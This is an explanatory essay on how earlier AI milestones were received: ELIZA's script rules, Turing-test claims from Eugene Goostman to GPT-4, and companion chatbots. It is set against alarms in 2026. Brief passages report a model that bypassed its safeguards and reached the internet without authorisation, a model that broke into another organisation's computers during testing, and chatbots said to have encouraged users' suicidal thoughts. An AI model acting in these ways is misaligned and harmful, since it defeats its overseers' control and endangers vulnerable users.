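# Alarm over earlier AI milestones: chatbots, the Turing test and self-driving cars, and what the record says about the present

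## The question, the terms and a short timeline

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing in which researchers try to make machines do things people do with their minds, such as holding a conversation, answering questions or driving a car. The field got its name in the 1950s. Several times since then, a single program or machine has made the news as a milestone, meaning that many people took it as proof that computers had gained an important new ability. People have responded to these milestones with forecasts of much greater advances, and often with warnings.

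Chatbots, programs that exchange messages with people in ordinary language, have caused much of this excitement. The first famous one, ELIZA, picked keywords out of what the user typed and answered from a script, as the Los Angeles Times' *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966* (2026) recounts. ChatGPT and its competitors instead use large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text. These models build an answer by repeatedly choosing a plausible next word. Among physical machines, self-driving cars have drawn the most forecasts and fears, particularly robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver on board.

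In the autumn of 2026, warnings about AI, many from people who build it, reached heads of government and the front pages. The question is whether the reception of earlier AI systems helps us judge how seriously to take these warnings.

### Two arguments about the record

Some people argue that earlier AI milestones also caused alarm, but little of what was feared came about. The present alarm is of the same kind, they say, so it will pass too. Their argument depends most on the claim that the alarms are of the same kind, but they tend to spend the least time on that claim.

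In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls alarm over AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. The others he lists are a magazine's 1964 announcement that the age of famine had begun, the belief in the early 1970s that the earth could not support four billion people, and peak oil. He adds the old fear that automation will destroy jobs, which he traces back to the Luddites. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares current talk of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction with a century of confident forecasts that the next great war was certain or would end civilisation. Computers hardly appear in either list. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, comes closer to the subject by citing newspapers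 of the 1940s, which called the first electronic computers a controlled monster that might soon be in control.

Lewis's list counts as a failure a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed, by his figure, seven million over three years. Most people would say the warning was too high but roughly right. Lewis also allows one exception to his rule. He writes that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe, because there are thousands of warheads on missiles with a flight time of less than 40 minutes. That argument is based on what the weapons can do rather than on past panics, so it would be inconsistent for him to judge AI by the record alone without looking at what AI systems can do.

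The rival argument is that fears about earlier systems came to nothing because those systems were too weak to do what frightened people imagined. Present systems are not weak, on this view, so the earlier false alarms are a poor guide to them, or no guide at all.

In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes disappointment as the main theme of AI's history in the twentieth century, because methods that impressed on toy problems in the laboratory failed on practical ones. He says this changed in the 2010s, when neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote) began to do better than people expected in one application after another. He also notes that the criticism has changed from calling AI empty hype to calling it all-powerful.

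For the second half, people point to the pace of the past few years. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* contrasts the chatbots of 2022, which gave pithy replies, with their successors four years later, which find security holes in software and propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused the training of most of its capable models in September 2026 after one of them bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that a series of such incidents and researchers' warnings have moved a once abstract risk to the centre of public debate.

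Mhairi Aitken, formerly of the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, reads the incidents differently. She speaks of waves of mass panic in an interview with Sparkes for *هل يخرج الذكاء الاصطناعي حقاً عن السيطرة؟* (an Arabic article whose title asks whether AI is really getting out of control). When a model being tested for hacking ability breaks into another organisation's computers, she blames the company for running the test without proper safeguards. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't answer the rival argument, which is about the model's ability.

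A better reason for caution about the rival argument is that people have believed it before. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1960 that machines with general superhuman intelligence would arrive within ten years, and he too thought the machines of his day were the ones that mattered. Even if the argument succeeds, it only removes a reason for calm, and someone still has to show that the harm is likely.

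The two sides accept that most of the early fears came to little, but they disagree about why. One explanation is that people overreact to new machines whatever the machines can do, in which case fears should prove exaggerated in 2026 as they did in 1966. The other is that the fears came to little because the machines were weak, so the pattern will last only until machines become capable enough. A column in the Sun Journal allows for both, saying that anxieties about AI have barely changed in close to a century and that recent advances have brought the machines nearer to the ones people imagined. Choosing between the explanations requires checking what the system in each case actually did.

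### Alarm and hype

An alarm is a public warning that an AI system, or one soon to follow, will do serious harm. Hype is a claim that a system does, or will soon do, more than the evidence supports. Both can rest on the same inflated belief, though people usually place them on opposite sides of a debate. Suppose a company delights investors and frightens young lawyers by announcing that its program will handle any legal case by next year. If the program then cannot read a contract reliably, both groups were wrong about what it could do.

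In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball applies this to the present, arguing that boosters and doomers both end up proclaiming the technology's awesome power. Haigh uses the scholar Lee Vinsel's word "critihype" for warnings that support the seller's own claims. His example is the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts, many of them senior managers in the industry, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He thinks the name "artificial intelligence" helps make such warnings persuasive. He suspects that people told "large language models will kill us all" would ask how exactly, whereas everyone has seen a film in which an artificial intelligence tries to kill us.

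Aitken suggests that companies have a motive to warn about AI. Tales of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, raise excitement and investment, she says, and companies that look responsible may persuade lawmakers to leave them alone. The second part fits the events of late 2026 poorly, since Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, was by then asking Congress to give the government power to halt the development of advanced systems. If a warning benefits the person who gives it, that is a reason to check the claimed ability independently, but the claim may still prove true.

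People can also be alarmed about AI without believing the hype. An opinion piece, Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart* (2026), argues that AI is not intelligent at all, and that this will lead to catastrophe because people have handed important decisions to programs that are often wrong. Learning that the systems were worse than advertised would deepen this worry, but it would relieve most of those who signed the 2023 statement.

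### Four claims inside one warning

That contrast is easier to examine if we separate the four claims that any alarm contains, openly or by implication: what the system can do, when it will be able to do it, what harm will follow, and what people should do about it.

Here is an invented warning. "Within two years a computer program will be able to imitate any customer's voice on the telephone. Thieves will use it to empty thousands of savings accounts. Banks must stop taking instructions by phone." The ability is imitating a voice well enough to fool a bank clerk. The date is two years away, the harm is large-scale theft, and the remedy is ending telephone banking.

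Each of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right. The program might arrive in seven years instead of two. It might arrive on time but cause few thefts, because clerks already call customers back before moving large sums. Thieves might empty the accounts with a cruder trick that needs no imitation, so the harm would occur whether or not the claim about ability was right. Or the first three claims might be right but the remedy poor, because it would shut out customers who cannot use a website.

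A warning can easily fail even when each of its claims is likely. Suppose a reader gives the claim about ability an 80% chance of being right, the date an 80% chance if the first claim holds, and the harm an 80% chance if both hold. The chance that everything happens as described is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one in two. If nothing has happened after two years, the reader knows that at least one claim was wrong, but not yet which one. Voice imitation may still be possible, because the mistake could have been about the date or the harm.

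Writers on the present alarm often seem to disagree about all four claims when they disagree about only one. *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* accepts the claim about ability, granting that those who forecast rapid improvement were clearly correct, but it doubts the claim about consequences and asks where the economic growth and the job losses are. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, whom Sparkes also interviews, doubts that any current system is truly intelligent, but he thinks that a real, if limited, risk deserves planning now, whether the dangerous system is close or years away. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that American officials took a similar position on weaknesses in encryption in December 2026. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but still wanted organisations to change their systems as soon as possible.

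### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning whose predicted harm did not come within the time stated or implied. A miss is a harm that came without a warning, or after people had dismissed one. In the bank example, the warning is a false alarm if two years pass and the savings are safe. If the banks dismiss the warning and the thefts follow, it is a miss, because those who needed to act on the warning did not.

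A warning needs a date before it can be judged a false alarm, and many warnings about AI give a distant one or none. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes the British mathematician Alan Turing on machines that would outstrip human beings. He thought the prospect was remote, but that if it came at all it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control." His warning can't be called a false alarm before about 2950. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that runaway machine intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, so a few years remain before his forecast can be judged.

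Warnings stated as probabilities are also hard to judge. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was greater than 10 per cent. If people are still here in 2036, his warning will count as a false alarm under the definition. But someone who puts the chance at a little over 10 per cent still expects humanity to survive, so survival would hardly show that the estimate was wrong. Testing such estimates requires many similar forecasts with known outcomes, which we can't get for human extinction.

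Warnings that people heed are also hard to classify. If the banks do stop taking instructions by telephone and no thefts follow, the episode counts as a false alarm, even though the warning may have prevented the thefts. The label means only that the harm did not happen, and the reason has to be looked up case by case.

### Timeline

- **1950:** Turing proposes the "imitation game", in which a judge who sees only text tries to tell a machine from a person.
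- **1966:** Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT publishes a description of ELIZA.
- **1986:** Attendance at AI conferences peaks before a long slump, the "AI winter", which Haigh traces in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*.
- **2011:** Apple builds the voice assistant Siri into the iPhone.
- **2018:** A test car that Uber is running in self-driving mode kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.
- **2022:** The Google engineer Blake Lemoine claims that a chatbot has become sentient, and Google fires him, an episode retold by Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*
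- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2023:** Hundreds of machine learning experts sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announces that he is leaving Anthropic and accuses the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.
- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic puts off the training of its next model until at least January, as reported by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.
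- **2 December 2026:** The US National Security Agency and eight technology companies urge organisations to replace their encryption because of new discoveries made with AI, according to Sabin and Olson (2026), in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*.

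## ELIZA: why people credited a simple program with understanding

ELIZA is the easiest of the famous AI systems to check because its inventor published its rules and a sample of the conversation they produced. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted readers to see how simple the program was. In his January 1966 paper, *ELIZA*, he observed that programs can dazzle even experienced people until someone explains them in plain language. Then the "magic crumbles away", and the observer decides that he could have written the program himself. Weizenbaum added that few programs needed such an explanation more than ELIZA.

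The treatment did not work very well, and people who used ELIZA, including some who knew it was a program, kept talking to it as if it were listening. Writers now call this the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies look like those of someone who understands.

ELIZA took its keywords and replies from a separate file, which Weizenbaum called a script, and anyone could write a new script without changing the program. The script that made ELIZA famous was DOCTOR, which had it answer roughly as certain psychotherapists would. The user typed a statement at a typewriter linked to a shared IBM computer, pressed the carriage return twice, and waited for the typewriter to print the answer. Users had to avoid question marks, because the computer treated one as a command to delete the line.

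### From a typed sentence to a reply

The program went through the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary tried by 1966 held about 50 keywords, so most words in a typical sentence had no entry.

Some keywords outrank others. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me", which contains both "I" and "everybody". A reply built on "I" would be dull, such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you." But people who say "everybody" usually have a particular person in mind, so he gave that word the higher rank, and the program can answer "Who in particular are you thinking of". In the DOCTOR script, "computer" and "machine" have the top rank, 50. If the user mentions either, the program builds its reply on that word, for instance "Do computers worry you".

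During the scan, the program also swaps certain words, so that "my" becomes "your" and "you" becomes "I". It keeps only one phrase. When it reaches a comma or a full stop, it deletes everything after that point if it has already found a keyword, and everything before it if it has not.

The remaining text goes through two kinds of rule. A decomposition rule is a template that cuts the text into numbered parts, and a reassembly rule is a stock phrase with a gap for one of those parts. Weizenbaum compares the procedure to a foreigner with a good ear and little English, who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and politely asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

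His paper works through the sentence "You are very helpful":

1. The scan finds the keyword "you" and replaces it with "I". The text is now "I are very helpful", which is bad English, but the user never sees it.
2. The program tries the first template listed for "you", which is (0 I remind you of 0). A zero stands for any number of words, including none. The text does not contain "remind you of", so the template fails.
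3. The next template is (0 I are 0). This one fits, and it cuts the text into four parts: an empty one, "I", "are", and "very helpful".
4. The first reassembly rule for that template is "What makes you think I am 4". The program puts the fourth part in place of the number and types "What makes you think I am very helpful".
5. It records that it has used this rule, so the next sentence that fits the template will get the next reply on the list, "Does it please you to believe I am 4".

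Nothing here depends on what "helpful" means. "You are very purple" would get the same reply with one word changed.

The last step explains one of the better moments in the conversation that Weizenbaum printed. The user, a young woman talking about her family, types that the program is not very aggressive, and it answers "What makes you think I am not very aggressive". A little later she types "You are afraid of me", and it answers "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you". This second reply sounds like a therapist calmly turning an accusation around, but the program used it because it was the second item on the list.

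When the program finds no keyword, it usually prints a remark that fits anything, such as "Please go on" or "What does that suggest to you". But whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program also rewrites a copy of the sentence with one of four phrases picked at random and stores it. If a later sentence contains no keyword and an internal counter is in the right state, it prints the oldest stored copy. Early in the published conversation, the young woman mentions that her boyfriend made her come there. Near the end, after saying that her father is afraid of everybody, she types the single word "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". It does so because it could not match her input and had an old sentence stored, but a reader naturally supposes that it has connected the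 boyfriend with the bullies.

For decades people knew how ELIZA worked only from the paper and from imitations. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who wrote the book *Inventing ELIZA*, describe finding the original code in MIT's archives in 2021. The code treats "but" as a stopping point, like a comma, a small detail that the paper does not mention. This explains an oddity in the printed conversation. The young woman told the program that it was not very aggressive but she thought it didn't want her to notice that. Under the published rules, the reply should have repeated the second half of her sentence as well. The program stopped at "but", which is why the printed reply ends at "aggressive".

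Berry and colleagues object to the usual picture of ELIZA as a simple pattern-matching therapist. They count at least five major versions, list scripts for tutoring mathematics, discussing a poet's work and parodying Richard Nixon, and say that MIT and Harvard used a later version for teaching. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum never meant to invent a chatbot and was building a platform for research on how people and machines interpret and misinterpret each other. These accounts change our understanding of the engineering and of Weizenbaum's aims more than our understanding of DOCTOR. The code was 411 lines long, according to Software Heritage's *ELIZA*, and the replies that impressed people came from the steps described above.

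### A role that excused ignorance

ELIZA would quickly have failed as a travel agent, so Weizenbaum needed a conversation "in which one of the parties doesn't have to know anything", as he told a newspaper in 1984. He chose a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who let the client take the lead. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes the interview, in which he added that ten more minutes' thought might have led him to a bartender. The Los Angeles Times, however, reports that a barman was his first idea.

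Casting ELIZA as a psychiatrist works because the user assumes there is understanding behind its replies. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", you assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption, whether or not it is true, and that it lets the speaker keep a sense of "being heard and understood". The speaker then defends this impression by crediting the partner with knowledge, insight and reasoning.

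He thought this happened between people too. HackerNoon's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* reprints a passage in which he tells the historian Pamela McCorduck that people at cocktail parties often give suitable answers to remarks they haven't really understood, and the talk goes on for a long time. He called this a necessary mechanism and said it was not cheating. A listener who demanded full understanding at every step would never finish a conversation.

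The setting helped too. Weizenbaum reported that ELIZA performed best when someone first told users to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. This gave the users a part to play as well, and a cooperative patient says the kind of thing DOCTOR had rules for.

The therapist role hides the program's lack of understanding only as long as the answer doesn't matter. In the printed conversation, the young woman says that she needs some help, and the program prints a question about what it would mean to her if she got some help, which passes for a good question. The same rule in the script would answer "I need an ambulance" with "What would it mean to you if you got an ambulance".

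Weizenbaum proposed testing whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what he hears, which is stricter than testing whether he can keep a conversation going. He thought every teacher should know this test. ELIZA could not pass it because the program discarded nearly everything the user typed. A better program, he suggested, would notice when a man who had said he was unmarried later mentioned his wife, and would infer that he was perhaps widowed or divorced. It would also have to show the limits of its understanding so that the user could correct it, whereas ELIZA's main purpose so far had been to hide those limits.

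### How good the evidence was

Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many subjects he had, how many were hard to convince, or what anyone had told them beforehand. He seems to have known that this was weak evidence, because in the same passage he asked how to design a more rigorous test. He suggested some possibilities, such as making the program worse in controlled steps to find the point at which people stopped believing in it.

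Most retellings rest instead on an anecdote that does not appear in the 1966 paper. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) traces it to an article Weizenbaum published in 1967. He wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked one day to try it. She knew that she was talking to a machine, but after typing a few sentences in front of him, she asked whether he would mind leaving the room. Weizenbaum used the story in 1967 to show how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. He told essentially the same story in 1976, this time as evidence that a brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

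The project's researchers accept that the secretary used ELIZA, but they have searched the laboratory's staff lists and have not identified her. A person who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s claims to have been introduced to the program by the secretary on a visit to MIT, but could not supply a name the project could confirm. Weizenbaum is the only other source for the account.

Later writers have often confused Weizenbaum's secretary with the young woman in the printed conversation, whose origins are unclear. In an archived version dated 22 March 1965, the young woman hopes to get along with her father, but in the 1966 paper it is her mother. Someone edited the records by hand, and the project thinks it likely that Weizenbaum assembled the text from several conversations. The Los Angeles Times says that he evidently wrote it himself. IBM Alumni Australia's *ELIZA* (2026) recommends a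 new play in Melbourne, "inspired by true events", in which the secretary, named Becky, is also the test subject who confides in the machine.

There is decent evidence that Weizenbaum told this story early and stuck to it, but not much evidence for anything beyond that. Even if every detail is right, the story shows only that the secretary wanted privacy, which is less than people take from it. People also cover a diary when someone reads over their shoulder, and nobody concludes that they think the diary understands them. Weizenbaum would have had to ask the secretary to show that she credited the program with understanding.

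Two later definitions of the ELIZA effect, both of which the project quotes, claim more than that users wanted privacy. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described people reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words strung together by a computer. Sherry Turkle of MIT, who studies how people relate to machines, wrote that a very small amount of interactivity leads us to project our own complexity onto the object. A user may believe that a person is typing, believe that the program understands, or know that it doesn't and confide in it anyway. Weizenbaum's hard-to-convince subjects held the first belief. By his account, his secretary did not, and her case fits the third description at least as well as the second.

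ELIZA's 411 lines of code could make users feel understood, although the program understood nothing. Feeling understood is therefore almost no evidence that a machine understands, whether the user welcomes the machine or fears it. ELIZA's lack of understanding also doesn't show that later systems lack it, so each system has to be tested.

### What alarmed Weizenbaum

People's attachment to ELIZA startled Weizenbaum, but he broke with his colleagues over therapy. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford University psychiatrist who had been his friend and collaborator, saw a future for computer programs in mental health care. According to Smithsonian magazine, he believed they would work well because people found them hard to tell from a human therapist. The astronomer Carl Sagan liked the idea too, and in 1975 he imagined arrays of computer terminals, something like large telephone booths, where anyone could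 talk to an "attentive, tested and largely nondirective psychotherapist" for a few dollars a session. Weizenbaum came to call computerised psychiatry "an obscene idea".

Weizenbaum objected to using ELIZA to treat people, but not to psychiatrists as such or to using the program to study how people talk. He had worked with Massachusetts General Hospital while developing it, and one of the scripts that Berry and colleagues found was used for psychiatric research there.

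Some people also took ELIZA as proof that researchers had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that no such solution exists, and that absolute understanding is impossible for people as well as machines. He wrote that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose. On this view, a program's success at chatting is no evidence that it could make a diagnosis.

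Weizenbaum drew a political conclusion from these reactions. He wrote that even educated people make "enormously exaggerated attributions" to a technology they do not understand, and that if the public's picture of computers is wildly wrong, its decisions about them will be wrong too. His alarm was about hype, because he expected harm from people who believed too much of a weak machine. The machine's weakness therefore did not reassure him.

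Weizenbaum developed the argument at length in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In it, he opposed a group he called the "artificial intelligentsia", who held that machines could range over every domain of human thought. He did not need to prove them wrong about this, because he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them". His objection would still apply even if a program were shown to perform as well as a human therapist.

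He also made a more modest argument, which is easier to accept. Nobody knows how to make computers wise, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This argument is limited to "now", so unlike the other, it would lapse if someone found out how to make a computer wise.

The case for the absolute version seems to rest on Weizenbaum's idea of responsibility. *Inventing ELIZA* summarises his view that computers have no sense of justice and cannot take on a responsibility toward anyone. His example was the Vietnam War, where he claimed that computers effectively chose which hamlets to bomb and that the officers who operated them "had not the slightest idea" what went on inside. If that was so, none of the officers could give a reason for the choice, and a more accurate computer would not have changed this.

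John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review and accused Weizenbaum of a "more-human-than-thou" attitude. He also argued that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people".

McCarthy's reply is a serious challenge to Weizenbaum, since anyone who wants to forbid a treatment that works should be able to say what a recovered patient has lost because a machine did the listening. It also addresses the modest argument on its own terms, because a program that really cured people would presumably have whatever the task required. But it doesn't refute the absolute argument. McCarthy judges the practice by its results, and Weizenbaum had already denied that results settle the matter, so McCarthy is only restating their disagreement. His defense also depended on a program being able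 to cure people, which someone still had to show.

The two men also clashed over surveillance. Weizenbaum warned that "listening machines" would make it much easier to monitor telephone calls. McCarthy called the suggestion that the Pentagon would put speech recognition to this use "biased, baseless, false". Smithsonian magazine points to the later debates over government surveillance under the Patriot Act, which show that such uses did not stay theoretical. Weizenbaum was right about how the technology could be used, but this doesn't show what the Pentagon intended in the 1970s, which was part of what McCarthy disputed.

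### From DOCTOR to companion chatbots

McCarthy's question has become practical because people now use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford who counts Weizenbaum as an influence, says that comparing modern chatbots with ELIZA is like calling a 747 similar to the Wright brothers' plane. A large language model can take account of what the user wrote earlier in the conversation, and it can often draw a sensible conclusion from it, which was Weizenbaum's test. A user who credits it with some understanding is therefore not making quite the same mistake as ELIZA's users. Whether the program cares about the user is a separate question, and care is a large part of what a companion seems to offer.

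Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes Turkle as saying that whenever a program says "I", it is a deception. By that standard DOCTOR was already deceptive when it told the young woman "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". Newer products can add a tone of voice. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, Turkle describes a 2024 version of ChatGPT whose speech catches in a way that sounds like concern. Weizenbaum feared that interfaces could be used to manipulate people's wish for company and trust. Mark Marino of the University of Southern California, who co-wrote *Inventing ELIZA*, told the Los Angeles Times that developers have learned from ELIZA but have read it as "a how-to manual". That is a critic's judgement of their motives, but the main purpose of some products is now plainly to invite the attachment that Weizenbaum came upon by accident.

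Smithsonian magazine cites a 2025 study in which 72 per cent of teenagers had talked to an AI companion and more than half did so regularly. It also describes frequent reports of chatbots setting off paranoid or delusional thinking, sometimes in people with no history of mental illness. Parents of teenagers who died by suicide have said publicly that chatbots encouraged their children's suicidal thoughts. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that people can form powerful attachments to bots that lack the ethical training and oversight to handle them. Counsellors and psychiatrists need a licence to treat people, but the magazine describes the chatbots that people use in their place as largely unregulated. The companies say they are strengthening safeguards.

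These reports are grave, but they don't show how common the harm is. The 72 per cent figure measures use, and it includes everyone who tried a companion once out of curiosity. With so many users, some people in crisis will be talking to a chatbot whatever effect it has on them, so each case has to be judged by what the chatbot wrote. The parents specifically describe encouragement, which makes their accusation stronger than one based only on timing. A language model can agree, elaborate and urge, while DOCTOR could do little more than repeat a user's words with a stock phrase attached.

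Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, treat much of the present anxiety about AI as a moral panic, meaning a wave of public fear out of proportion to the harm that set it off. AI companions are one of their examples. They write that the public fixates on social isolation and on machines replacing human relationships, even when empirical findings indicate that the initial fears are often exaggerated. They cite one reference for this. Even if they are right, their claim is about loneliness and lost friendships, so it leaves open whether chatbots have fed delusions or encouraged suicide.

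The effect of companion chatbots on loneliness is hard to study because people choose whether to use them. If a survey finds that heavy users are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have drawn them away from their friends, or they may have turned to it because they had few friends. To separate the two, researchers have to randomly assign who uses a chatbot and how much, then compare the groups some weeks later. The same design would also help test McCarthy's view, since it could show that users got better. It would not help much with suicide, which is too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect a change. For that, investigators have to examine individual cases and read the conversations.

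Half a century later, Weizenbaum has proved right that people would form attachments to programs quickly and with little encouragement. His anecdote was weak evidence, but there is now much better evidence from companion chatbots, including users who say they have fallen in love with them. He was also right that people would take intimate troubles to machines that cannot be held responsible for their advice. His phrase about delusional thinking in normal people seemed exaggerated when DOCTOR was his only example. Some reports now fit it, but they don't show that this happens to more than a small fraction of users.

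ELIZA therefore does not fit well in a list of past panics that came to nothing. Most of the early excitement came from people who looked forward to cheap therapy, and the alarm came largely from the man who had built the program. He did not say when the harms he warned of would occur, so his warning cannot count as a false alarm, and the reported harms resemble what he described. People also became attached to ELIZA when it was as weak as a chatbot can be, which does not fit neatly with the view that early fears failed only because early machines were weak. The gravest reports came later, with programs that can say something new, but those programs also have far more users than ELIZA had, and either change could explain why the later reports are graver.

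Events cannot test Weizenbaum's central claim. If a careful trial found that a companion chatbot relieved depression, that would settle the question for McCarthy, but Weizenbaum would reply that he had never denied a chatbot could do this.

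## The Turing test: claims to have passed it and how they were received

In 1966 Weizenbaum wanted a stricter way to find out whether people took ELIZA for a human being. Alan Turing had described one in 1950, as an indirect way of asking whether machines can think. In his test, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen machine and an unseen person, then has to say which is which. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced, on poor evidence, that a program had passed. Researchers made the same claim in 2025 on much better evidence, but their announcement seems to have caused less of a stir.

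### Turing's game and his forecast

In Turing's first version of the game, a judge exchanges messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would go wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) treats this comparison as the real criterion, so the machine has to deceive the judge as often as a man would, whatever that rate is. Most later experimenters have dropped the roles of man and woman and simply ask the judge which player is human.

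In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge, given five minutes to ask questions, would identify the players correctly no more than 70% of the time. Some later writers turned the implied 30% error rate into a pass mark. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call the figure arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. Wellyanto and colleagues say outright that it belongs to a separate prediction about the year 2000. That seems right, since predicting a result does not make it the standard for passing.

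The confusion matters because 30% is low. A judge who tossed a coin would choose the machine half the time, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person should score about 50%. At 30%, the judge correctly identifies the machine in seven games out of ten.

Many experimenters use a simpler game with one hidden partner, who is either a person or a machine. If judges call the machine human 50% of the time in this game, the result is harder to interpret, because it depends partly on how readily they call anyone human. We also need to know how often the same judges call real people human.

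Programs entered tests of this kind long before they had much chance of passing. In 1972 Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist whose hopes for computer therapy had dismayed Weizenbaum, and his colleagues described PARRY, a program that used stock patterns to imitate a patient with schizophrenia. Wellyanto and colleagues note that ELIZA became a candidate for Turing's test by accident, over Weizenbaum's objections, but that PARRY was explicitly tested on whether people could tell it from a real patient. Expert judges tested programs each year from 1990 to 2020 in a competition called the Loebner Prize. The organisers awarded smaller prizes every year but never the grand prize, which was reserved for a program that passed convincingly.

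### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. After five-minute typed conversations, ten of the thirty judges mistook a program called Eugene Goostman for a human. The university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time and called this a milestone in computing history. The BBC, the Guardian and many other outlets carried the claim in their headlines.

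Goostman played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. A judge who believed this would forgive clumsy English, gaps in general knowledge and sudden changes of subject. DOCTOR's role as a therapist had similarly let it ask about boats without seeming ignorant.

Critics replied within days. Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt pointed out that the "supercomputer" in the announcement was an ordinary chatbot. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, published his conversation with a version of the program online. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it put off answering and asked where he was from.

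The numbers were weak even if we accept 30% as the pass mark. Ten judges out of thirty is 33%, and if two of the ten had decided otherwise the figure would have been 27%. With so few judges, luck plays a large part. A standard way to allow for it is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true rates that fit reasonably well with an observed one. For an observed rate p in n trials, its limits are

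(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 1/3 and n = 30, this comes to 0.352 ± 0.160, or about 19% to 51%. At the lower end, judges would unmask the program four times out of five. At the upper end, they would do no better than by guessing. The contest therefore could not show that Goostman would fool 30% of judges in the long run, and it was further still from showing that people could not tell the program from a boy.

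In a later experiment, judges chose ELIZA as the human in 23% of games. A program with that true rate would still fool ten or more judges out of thirty about 13% of the time. Five programs took part in the 2014 contest, and the headlines were about the best of them. If all five had been at ELIZA's level and their results had been independent, there would have been an even chance that at least one of them reached ten. A contest of this size could therefore easily produce a "first pass" without any advance in the programs, although this doesn't show that Goostman was as weak as ELIZA, because the two experiments used different judges.

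### Three better experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California San Diego, began their tests of large language models with *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). They opened a website to the public and recruited players through social media. Each judge had up to five minutes with one hidden partner. 1,979 people completed 6,845 games, and the researchers analysed 4,730 of the games. They dropped nearly all the others because the judge had met only machines in the previous three games and might have come to expect one.

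The researchers wrote many prompts, or instructions telling a language model how to behave. In the most successful one, they told OpenAI's GPT-4 to be young, blunt and a little silly, to type mostly in lower case, and to be bad at maths and not very knowledgeable. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with this prompt and in 6% with the least successful one, although the 6% figure comes from only 18 games. They recognised real people as people in 66% of games and took ELIZA for a person in 22%, more often than they did any version of the older model GPT-3.5.

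So a good score still depended on a well-chosen character, which now had to hide GPT-4's extensive knowledge rather than excuse a program's limited knowledge, as it had for DOCTOR and Goostman.

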